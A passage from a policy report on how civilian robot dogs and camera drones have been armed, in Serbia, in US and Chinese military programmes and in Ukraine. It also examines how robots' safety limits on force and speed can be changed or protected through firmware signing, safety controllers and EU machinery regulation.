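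The Serbian army did not answer when Radio Free Europe asked where its armed robots were made. They resemble the D1 Max Pro from the Chinese company AgiBot, according to Mesazhi's *Serbia shfaq robotë të armatosur disa ditë pas hapjes së fabrikës kineze* (2026), an Albanian version of the broadcaster's report. Two weeks earlier, President Aleksandar Vučić had said that the state bought its robot dogs from Minth, according to Világgazdaság's *Aleksandar Vučić* (2026). Minth is a car-parts supplier that assembles AgiBot's robots at a new factory in Šabac. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega (2026) reports that the Serbian government gives its robot's maximum payload as 50 kg, which is also the D1 Max Pro's rated payload. The robots are therefore probably D1 Max Pros, but this is unconfirmed.

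AgiBot sells the D1 Max Pro as an industrial machine. Its manual, *智元 D1 MaxPro 产品说明书* (2026), describes a 68 kg chassis for carrying goods, inspecting waterworks and oil facilities, and patrolling for the police, and an AgiBot brochure adds emergency rescue. The police work means the robot may not be entirely civilian, but neither document offers it as a weapon carrier. The manual's legal notice bars people from riding the robot and restricts its use to adults, but it does not forbid arming it, whereas Boston Dynamics bans enabling any weapon.

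The robot's body has screw holes, and AgiBot invites users to make their own fixtures for whatever they want to carry. When somebody adds a load, the robot estimates its weight within about three seconds of standing up and adapts its walk. A robot that refused unregistered loads would need a similar measurement, so AgiBot already has part of what that feature would require. At present, the function helps the robot carry its load steadily, whether that load is a toolbox or a gun.

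AgiBot restricts the robot in software. It caps joint torque at 180 newton-metres, although the joints can deliver 300, and speed at 2 metres per second, although the robot reached 3 in the laboratory. These caps make sense for a heavy machine that might run into someone, but they do not limit the harm a rifle on its back can do.

This case differs from Unitree's mainly in how much warning there was. On 2 February 2026 Vučić told reporters that Serbia's next military parade would feature thousands of armed robots. According to *Vucic* (2026), a report by the Serbian news agency Tanjug, he was speaking at a presentation of AgiBot's robots, where he had been struck to hear that larger models could carry 100 kg. AgiBot almost certainly knew of the plan, and it or Minth could have made a sale conditional on keeping the robots unarmed. It is not publicly known whether either tried.

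Refusing the Serbian president would have been expensive for AgiBot, because Serbia is about to become its European manufacturing base. The Serbian government puts the initial investment in the factory at about 20 million euros, and Minth plans a robotics park costing about 200 million, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb (2026). Boston Dynamics had less at stake when it turned down a haunted house. AgiBot made no announcement about the factory and did not answer a German newspaper's questions about it.

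Vučić's account also suggests that keeping the robots steady was harder than attaching the weapons. He said Serbian experts had linked the software and made the robots into a weapon, and that the robots would have to complete at least 100 hours of movement without a fault before joining a unit. After the exercise he admitted that accurate shooting had been a challenge because the robots needed to be kept steady, the Bulgarian news site Taralezh (2026) reports. He didn't mention attaching the weapons as a problem, which is what one would expect of an army with workshops, though engineers might describe the work differently than a politician does.

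### Robots armed through official programmes

Armies can also commission armed robots, in which case a missing weapon mount isn't an obstacle. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is an intermediate case, because Ghost leaves arming the robot to its customers. In the summer of 2024, the US Army demonstrated one with a rifle in a small turret at Fort Drum, New York, as a defence against drones. Trevithick (2024), in *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones*, noted that the turret bore the logo of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and that Marine special forces were also evaluating rifle-armed Vision 60s. None of this counts as repurposing in the sense used here.

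In a newer American programme, the US military is buying 14 CODiAQ robots, four-legged weapon systems from Skyborne Technologies, along with 28 interchangeable weapon payloads. The Ukrainian news site Focus (2026) reports a total price of $6.5 million, including training and maintenance. That is about $464,000 per robot, more than 90 times the price of the Marines' Go1. US special forces and allied troops were to try the robots in real operations from October 2026. Focus treats the Vision 60 as a competitor and calls CODiAQ the first four-legged system designed for combat from the start.

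Part of the money pays for safety review and testing that the improvised versions lack. Because CODiAQ is a live weapon, it had to pass a Pentagon safety review, and testers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland checked that it could aim, control its fire and shut down when required. A Go1 with a launcher on its back has had no such review, so its operator and bystanders are probably in more danger from a misfire or a lost connection. That danger may discourage some careful people from building one but is unlikely to stop reckless ones.

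China's official counterpart is the "robot wolf", made by a subsidiary of China South Industries Group, a state-owned arms conglomerate. It first appeared in a military parade in 2025. Robot wolves can carry small missiles and grenade launchers. In March 2026, Chinese state television showed them in urban combat drills and said that the latest version could find and aim at targets itself, leaving the decision to fire to a human.

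Some Americans suspect that the wolves contain Unitree's technology. The House committee pointed to their resemblance to Unitree's B2 and to a partnership that Unitree signed in 2025 with a subsidiary of the same conglomerate, citing Chinese social media posts and news sites for both. Kharon investigated the connection a year later and found only that a transport-data firm had signed agreements with both Unitree and the company behind the wolves. This is weak evidence, and four-legged robots of similar size tend to look alike anyway, partly because so many are based on the same published research on low-geared legs.

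### Why few robot dogs have reached the front

Armed robot dogs have not been widely adopted in the war in Ukraine, although it offered an obvious opportunity to use them. Ukraine's army drew wide attention in August 2024 when it showed soldiers using four-legged robots. Over the next two years, observers rarely saw the robots on the battlefield, while wheeled ground robots became common. Focus mentions a Ukrainian soldier who described robot dogs in the fighting near Lyman in spring 2026, but no video has confirmed this.

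One practical reason is payload. According to Sega, a 50 kg wheeled robot called the Spider carries up to 100 kg, while an advanced four-legged robot of the same weight may carry only 10 kg. Legs also need about 12 motors, which drain the battery and give the robot more ways to break down. A machine costing tens of thousands of dollars is also an easy target for a cheap attack drone. Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, still sees some use for legs on difficult ground. Jared Keller, an American writer on weapons technology, told Radio Free Europe that Serbia's display may have had more to do with signalling than with how it intends to fight.

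So the scarcity of armed robot dogs in combat doesn't show that civilian design features are holding anyone back. Soldiers had something better.

### Camera drones in Ukraine

Soldiers on both sides of the war in Ukraine mostly had small drones. One was the Mavic, a folding camera drone from the Chinese company DJI that weighs about a kilogram, has no rails or weapon mount, and can lift little beyond its own camera. Soldiers bought Mavics in 2022 to look for targets, and soon used them to drop grenades as well. The missing mount and tiny payload should have been most likely to protect people in this case, but they did not stop soldiers from arming the drone.

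The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing roughly 10,000 drones of all types a month. That year Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said the country was buying about 60% of the world's output of Mavics. By February 2025 the institute attributed 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small tactical drones.

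The most careful count of harm to people covers only civilians. The United Nations Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine found that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024. The true figures are higher, because the mission counts only cases it can verify and has little access to occupied territory. Neither army publishes a comparable count for soldiers, who have certainly died in far greater numbers.

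These figures include casualties from drones built as weapons as well as from repurposed civilian products. Many of the drones are first-person-view attack drones, which a pilot wearing a video headset flies into the target. Workshops and factories build them as weapons, often from parts made for hobbyists. Nobody has published a reliable split between those and converted camera drones, but converted drones do account for some of the civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch's June 2025 report *Hunted From Above* identified DJI models among the quadcopters that Russian forces used to attack civilians in Kherson.

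DJI responded earlier and more concretely than any maker of robot dogs has. In April 2022 it said it made its products only for civilian use and opposed attaching weapons to them. It also said it barred distributors from selling to customers who clearly planned military use and from helping to modify drones for that use. Later that month it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. A spokesperson told Reuters that the aim was to help ensure nobody used its drones in combat.

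Drones kept arriving through volunteers, resellers and third countries. Shmyhal made his claim about the Mavic more than a year after the suspension, so even if he exaggerated the share, DJI had not cut off supply. The company might have done more, for example by tracing serial numbers recovered from the battlefield to the shops that sold the drones. But it sold a popular consumer product worldwide, and someone buying drones for the war in a third country can look exactly like an ordinary customer, such as a wedding photographer. The next section covers another possible control, DJI's software restrictions on where drones may fly.

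The suspension ended direct sales and probably raised prices and caused delays. Two armies at war could cope with the higher prices and delays. A lone attacker might not, but would need only one drone, and sales measures are much better at limiting thousands of purchases than at stopping one.

### What the cases reveal about missing mounts

Leaving off the weapon mount makes very little difference to an army or a well-equipped group. The evidence for this is good because it comes from several countries, robots from at least two makers and, in Ukraine, an enormous number of drones. The result is also predictable. These groups already had weapons, people trained to use them, places to test and legal permission, so adding a bracket was a small part of the job.

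The evidence is much weaker on casual misuse, in which a person with ordinary tools arms a robot on impulse or for attention.

Nearly every robot case became public because the people behind it wanted it to be seen. The Russian robot was shown at a trade fair, the Marines and the Chinese army released videos, the college posted its footage, and Vučić announced the Serbian robots two weeks ahead. People who tried to attach a gun to a robot dog and gave up would have no reason to tell anybody, and those who succeeded and wanted to use it would have good reason to keep it secret.

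No one has counted the people who never tried to arm a robot because it offered no obvious way to do it. Unitree sold 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and the cases from that year involve at least three of its machines, or about one in 6,000. This rate is unreliable because the armed robots may have been bought earlier and secret conversions are missing. Most customers would also never arm a robot whatever its design, so the rate would be low whether missing mounts deterred thousands of people or none.

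The private examples are too few to show whether the extra work of attaching a weapon deters people. The flamethrower robot, the gun videos that prompted the 2022 letter and MSCHF's paintball gun show that small companies and hobbyists can arm a robot. But these makers were unusually motivated, and none of the robot cases described here involved an attack on a person. An hour's extra work might deter an impulsive owner, as a locked cabinet sometimes does, or the owner might just tape a weapon on.

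Researchers could test whether sealing a robot's body makes it harder to arm without waiting for incidents. They could give people of ordinary skill either a robot with mounting rails or a similar one with a sealed body, ask them to attach a harmless dummy load that stays on while the robot walks, and compare how many succeed and how long they take. A difference of five minutes would suggest that sealing the body is hardly worth the lost usefulness. If half the participants with sealed robots gave up, makers would have a reason to offer a sealed version to the public. The experiment would not show whether sealing stops armies, or somebody who gives the robot's own gripper something dangerous to hold.

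## Whether limits survive changes to settings, firmware and parts

The people who armed robots and drones rarely needed to raise a limit on force or speed, because a weapon supplies its own energy. Someone who wanted to hurt people with a robot's own arms or weight would often need to raise one. How hard that is depends on how the limit is implemented. An owner may be able to change some limits from a menu in a minute, while changing others would require a workshop and a new motor.

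### Where each limit sits

| Limit | Where it sits | What would raise or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Force, speed or power preset on an arm | Settings of the safety controller | Access to the settings |
| Collision detection | Safety controller or ordinary software | Access to the settings |
| Energy cap or energy tank | Ordinary control software | Access to the settings, or new software |
| Compliance imitated in software | Ordinary control software | Access to the settings, or new software |
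| Cap on grip or joint torque | Firmware | New firmware |
| Recognition of sharp tools, refusal of harmful tasks | AI model and the software around it | New software, or sometimes just a different request |
| Greatest force a joint can deliver | Motor, its electronics and gearing | Replaced parts, perhaps with a stronger frame and battery |
| Low reflected inertia | Motor and gearing | Replaced parts |
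| Soft padding | Outer covers | Removed parts |
| Gripper that cannot hold a knife | End effector | Replaced gripper |
| No weapon mount | Shape of the body | Added parts |
| Low energy in a fall | Mass and height | Added load, or a redesign |
| Ban on weapons | Contract | No change to the robot; the buyer breaks the promise |

Limits built into a robot's hardware can be easier to change than limits set in its firmware. Swapping a gripper may take a few screws, and a robot gets heavier as soon as it picks something up, whereas a firmware cap on a well-locked robot could take an expert months to defeat.

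The bigger advantage of built-in limits is that someone has to get hold of each robot to change its parts, but they can install modified software on a thousand robots of the same model almost as easily as on one, sometimes over the internet. Many AI models for robots are too large to run on board, so the robot gets its commands from a remote server. Sinha and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises this link could issue motion commands. A force limit inside the robot would still apply unless the attacker could also change it.

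SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reports that the security firm IOActive showed how a remote attacker could alter a collaborative robot's safety settings. IOActive had examined robots from six makers, including Universal Robots. According to Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, the company's robots now have a separate password for safety functions and log security-relevant changes to the configuration. In 2026 Universal Robots released an update for another remotely exploitable flaw and urged all customers to install it.

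### DJI's flight restrictions

The drone maker DJI's no-fly zones were probably the longest public test of a configured limit on a civilian robot. From 2013, DJI's software compared a drone's satellite position with a stored map and kept the drone out of certain areas, such as the surroundings of large airports. After an off-duty government employee crashed a DJI drone on the White House lawn in January 2015, the company blocked flights over central Washington. In 2017 it also blocked flights over much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was arming small drones.

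By then, hobbyists were sharing modified firmware that removed the zones, and at least one company was selling modifications. Some of its customers presumably had permission to fly and didn't want to wait for DJI to unlock the area. DJI closed the flaws and withdrew older versions of its firmware, and the hobbyists looked for new flaws. Soldiers in Ukraine later used modified firmware on a much larger scale. One Russian group said in 2025 that it had installed its version on more than 200,000 drones. The figure may be inflated, but it is plausible, because copying firmware takes almost no effort once it is written.

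In January 2025 DJI itself removed most of its automatic no-fly restrictions in the United States, after making similar changes in much of Europe the year before. Its drones now show warnings based on Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maps, and the pilot can dismiss them. DJI argued that responsibility belongs with the pilot and that regulators now have their own tools, such as Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight. The FAA had never required the no-fly zones. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that automatic restrictions had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and he worried most about pilots who don't know the rules.

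It is hard to tell who was right. The aviation agency received 411 reports of drones flying illegally near US airports in the first three months of 2025, about a quarter more than a year earlier. But these reports are often unreliable, and a wave of alleged drone sightings over New Jersey that winter had made people more likely to look for drones and report them. DJI's restrictions also stayed on drones already in use until their owners updated, which took weeks or months.

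A company that can tighten a robot's configured limit with an update can also remove that limit from every unit it has sold.

### Speed limiters on electric bicycles

Ordinary owners of electric bicycles have an everyday reason to remove the limits on their motors. EU law treats an electric bicycle as a bicycle only if the motor's continuous rating is at most 250 watts and it stops assisting at 25 km/h. The European product standard requires makers to guard against tampering. Bosch's drives, for example, cut the motor's assistance when they detect tampering, and after repeated detections a dealer has to reset them.

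People still tamper with electric bicycles. British police forces that answered a news agency's request seized 937 illegal electric bicycles in the year to August 2024, up from 511 the year before. These figures don't show how common tampering is, because they depend on how hard the police look and include bicycles that were too powerful from the start.

Removing a speed limiter has more effect when the motor has spare capacity. On a flat road, an upright rider and bicycle weighing 100 kg together need about 175 watts at 25 km/h and 800 watts at 45 km/h. If the rider supplied 100 watts and the motor could never exceed 250 watts, removing the limiter would raise the top speed only to about 33 km/h. Many motors rated at 250 watts can peak at 600 watts or more, which would allow about 43 km/h. Japan's old 80-watt threshold for robots had the same weakness, since a motor's rating doesn't cap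 its peak power.

The comparison fits an owner who wants the robot to put away the cutlery faster, but it fits an attacker poorly because cyclists who remove a limiter want a quicker journey and bear much of the risk themselves. Limits are also easier to enforce on a road, where a police officer can see a bicycle doing 45 km/h uphill, than in a house, where nobody outside can see that a robot's force threshold has changed.

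### Pistols that resist conversion

Illegal conversion devices can make some semi-automatic pistols fire like machine guns. Police recovered 658 of these devices in 2019 and 5,816 in 2023, according to ATF, the US firearms bureau. Chicago sued the pistol maker Glock in 2024, arguing that its pistols were too easy to convert. In October 2025 California passed a law banning dealers from selling easily convertible pistols starting in July 2026, and Glock announced that it would replace many of its models with redesigned ones.

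It is too early to judge the redesign by crime figures. Millions of older pistols remain in circulation, and people who make conversion devices may adapt them to the new design. Humanoid makers are in a better position because they have sold only thousands of machines and could still change the design before most customers buy one.

In 1982 the US firearms bureau, ATF, ruled that certain semi-automatic pistols counted as machine guns because they were so easy to convert. Their makers had to redesign them to keep selling them as ordinary pistols, although the ruling did not apply to those already made. A regulator could also judge a robot by what a buyer could readily turn it into, by measuring its force with every configurable limit at its loosest.

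The analogy is limited because extra force has legitimate uses in a robot, such as lifting boxes and helping patients out of bed. Almost no civilian may lawfully own a newly made machine gun, so blocking pistol conversion deprives honest buyers of very little. Conversion also adds one well-defined function to a pistol, whereas a robot can hurt people in many ways, several of which need no conversion.

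### Making limits harder to change

Signed firmware is the basic defence for limits in software. It works like this:

1. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the firmware and signs it with a secret key.
2. A chip in the robot stores a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one.
3. When the robot starts, the chip computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature. If anybody has changed the firmware, the two don't match and the robot refuses to run it.

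IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* describes a draft European standard, EN 50742, that includes this check at start-up. An attacker can get past the check if the secret key leaks or the checking code has a flaw. The check alone doesn't protect settings, because a robot can run genuine firmware with its force threshold set to the maximum. The draft therefore also calls for strong authentication before anyone can change safety-relevant values.

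A separate safety controller has its own processor and can cut power to the motors regardless of what the main computer commands. This is the best protection against a faulty or manipulated AI model, but the controller enforces whatever limit somebody has entered. A safety password stops a stranger or a careless employee from changing that limit, but not an owner who has the password. A maker could also set a maximum at the factory, in memory that nobody can rewrite, and let customers choose only lower values.

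Paired parts extend this protection to the hardware. The controller checks an electronic identity in each motor or gripper and won't work with one it doesn't recognise. That would stop someone from just fitting a stronger motor, though a skilled person could replace the controller too. Pairing doesn't stop anyone from attaching an object that has no electronics, such as a blade taped to the arm.

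Tamper detection can record a change or make the robot respond to it. A broken seal or a log entry helps a factory find out who loosened a setting, and lets a second-hand buyer know about the change. Such evidence won't deter somebody who expects to be caught. A robot that shuts down when it detects tampering protects people sooner, but false alarms would be as much of a problem as they are in gunshot detection.

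A motor with no spare capacity doesn't need this electronic protection. The 5 kg arm from the discussion of energy budgets must hold 2 kg at full reach and can press down with 69 newtons. If its shoulder motor could briefly deliver three times the torque the job requires, the arm could press with about 157 newtons, more than ISO's limit for a squeeze on the chest. Electronics that physically cannot supply the extra current, or a clutch that slips above a certain torque, would keep the force near 69 newtons.

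Removing a robot's spare torque also limits what it can usefully do. An arm with just enough torque to hold its load cannot lift it quickly, and a legged robot needs a burst of torque to recover from a stumble. Designers could more easily remove the spare torque from a humanoid's arms than from its legs. AgiBot's D1 Max Pro has enough spare torque that new firmware could in principle raise its joint torque two thirds above the software cap.

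### What the standard and EU law require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 adds cybersecurity requirements, but only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety" (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). ISO also calls for a lockable selector for operating modes, which can be a key switch or an access code. Makers, including Dobot, have begun to certify robots against the new requirements. Robotics and Automation News (2026), in its report on Dobot, lists unauthorised access, configuration tampering and insecure updates among the threats.

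Universal Robots leaves some of the security work to the customer's side, telling the integrator to assess cyber threats and decide whether each installation needs more protection. That makes sense in a factory with an IT department, but a household has nobody to do it.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), goes further and applies from 20 January 2027. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must identify the safety software it is running and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, legitimate or not. Records of these changes and of new safety software must cover five years, and their only purpose is to let the maker show an authority that the machine complies.

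The regulation also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the risks. This goes beyond safety rules that consider only mistakes and faults. An owner who loosens the robot's limits is hardly a third party, but another clause partly covers this case. The maker must define the limits of each safety function, and the machine must prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could create a hazard. "Operator" includes people who install, adjust or repair the machine.

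The rule on foreseeable misuse is less helpful against weapons. The regulation, which defines such misuse much as ISO 12100 does, requires makers to design machines to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk, and to warn in the instructions about misuse that experience has shown might occur. After four years of armed robot dogs, one could argue that a manual should at least warn against mounting a gun. A court would have to go much further to conclude that the robot's body must be built to resist such mounting.

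Changing a robot's parts can also create legal duties. A "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that the maker did not plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* reports that, according to the Cypriot labour inspectorate, whoever makes such a change counts as the manufacturer and must certify the machine again. This should discourage a company from fitting stronger motors without a new risk assessment, but it will not deter someone planning an assault.

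The regulation excludes weapons, machinery specially designed for the military or police, and research machinery for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances that EU rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover, and it may take a legal dispute to settle whether a home humanoid is one of them.

Manufacturers tried to delay the rules on corruption. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to move them to 11 December 2027, when the main duties begin under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The signatories complained that the necessary standards would arrive too late. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they put the cost of compliance at more than 1 million euros per platform architecture, and the additional cost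 for certain makers at 5 million euros. The trade union confederation ETUC opposed any delay, arguing that companies had known about the dangers of remote access for years and that those that had done nothing would not use the extra time either.

The complaint about standards is partly justified, since EN 50742 was still in its final vote in October 2026, but the January date appears to stand. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation in July, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the change concerns AI. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI in machines by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP and the Swedish research institute RISE both still give 20 January 2027 as the general starting date. The Cyber Resilience Act already applies in part, and makers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September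 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

### Repair, research and owners' rights

A lock that stops an attacker from changing a robot can also stop its owner from fixing it. Unitree prohibits unauthorised disassembly, modification and "informal maintenance" of its robot dogs. If a leg motor fails after the maker has stopped selling spares, an owner who obeys these terms may have to scrap the robot. Because the terms are only a contract, they mostly inconvenience owners who are honest enough to follow them.

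Repair can also improve security. In *Uncovering Planned Obsolescence Practices In Robotics And What This Means For Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches, Glera-Picón and colleagues took apart three popular collaborative robots and found quality and safety flaws. They argue that owners who can repair their robots can deal with security flaws early. But they also bypassed hardware restrictions and gained full control, which they acknowledge is a security threat.

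Lawmakers have mostly favored the right to repair consumer products. Oregon restricted parts pairing for many electronic devices in 2024. An EU directive that member states had to apply from 31 July 2026 bars makers of listed products, such as washing machines and phones, from using hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have legitimate and objective reasons. Humanoid robots are not on the list. If legislators add them, preventing injury would be a much stronger reason to lock the force limit than to lock the battery cover.

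Researchers also need access, to test what happens when safety functions fail. Svarny and colleagues could test how hard the KUKA iiwa squeezes when nothing stops it because they were able to switch off its stop function. On a fully locked robot, only the maker could have done so. Universal Robots tells outside security researchers not to bypass or disable the safety system, or even measure its response, and to report at once if they think they have found a way to affect it. This is reasonable because careless tests can seriously injure someone, but buyers then have to rely on the maker to discover how the safety system fails.

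Makers could reduce these conflicts by restricting only changes that increase danger. Owners could lower a force limit freely but would need authorisation to raise it, and the controller could accept any replacement motor that an independent body had certified as no stronger than the original. Laboratories could buy unlocked robots under an agreement to keep them in a test cell. This scheme would cost money to run, and some unlocked robots would eventually reach the second-hand market.
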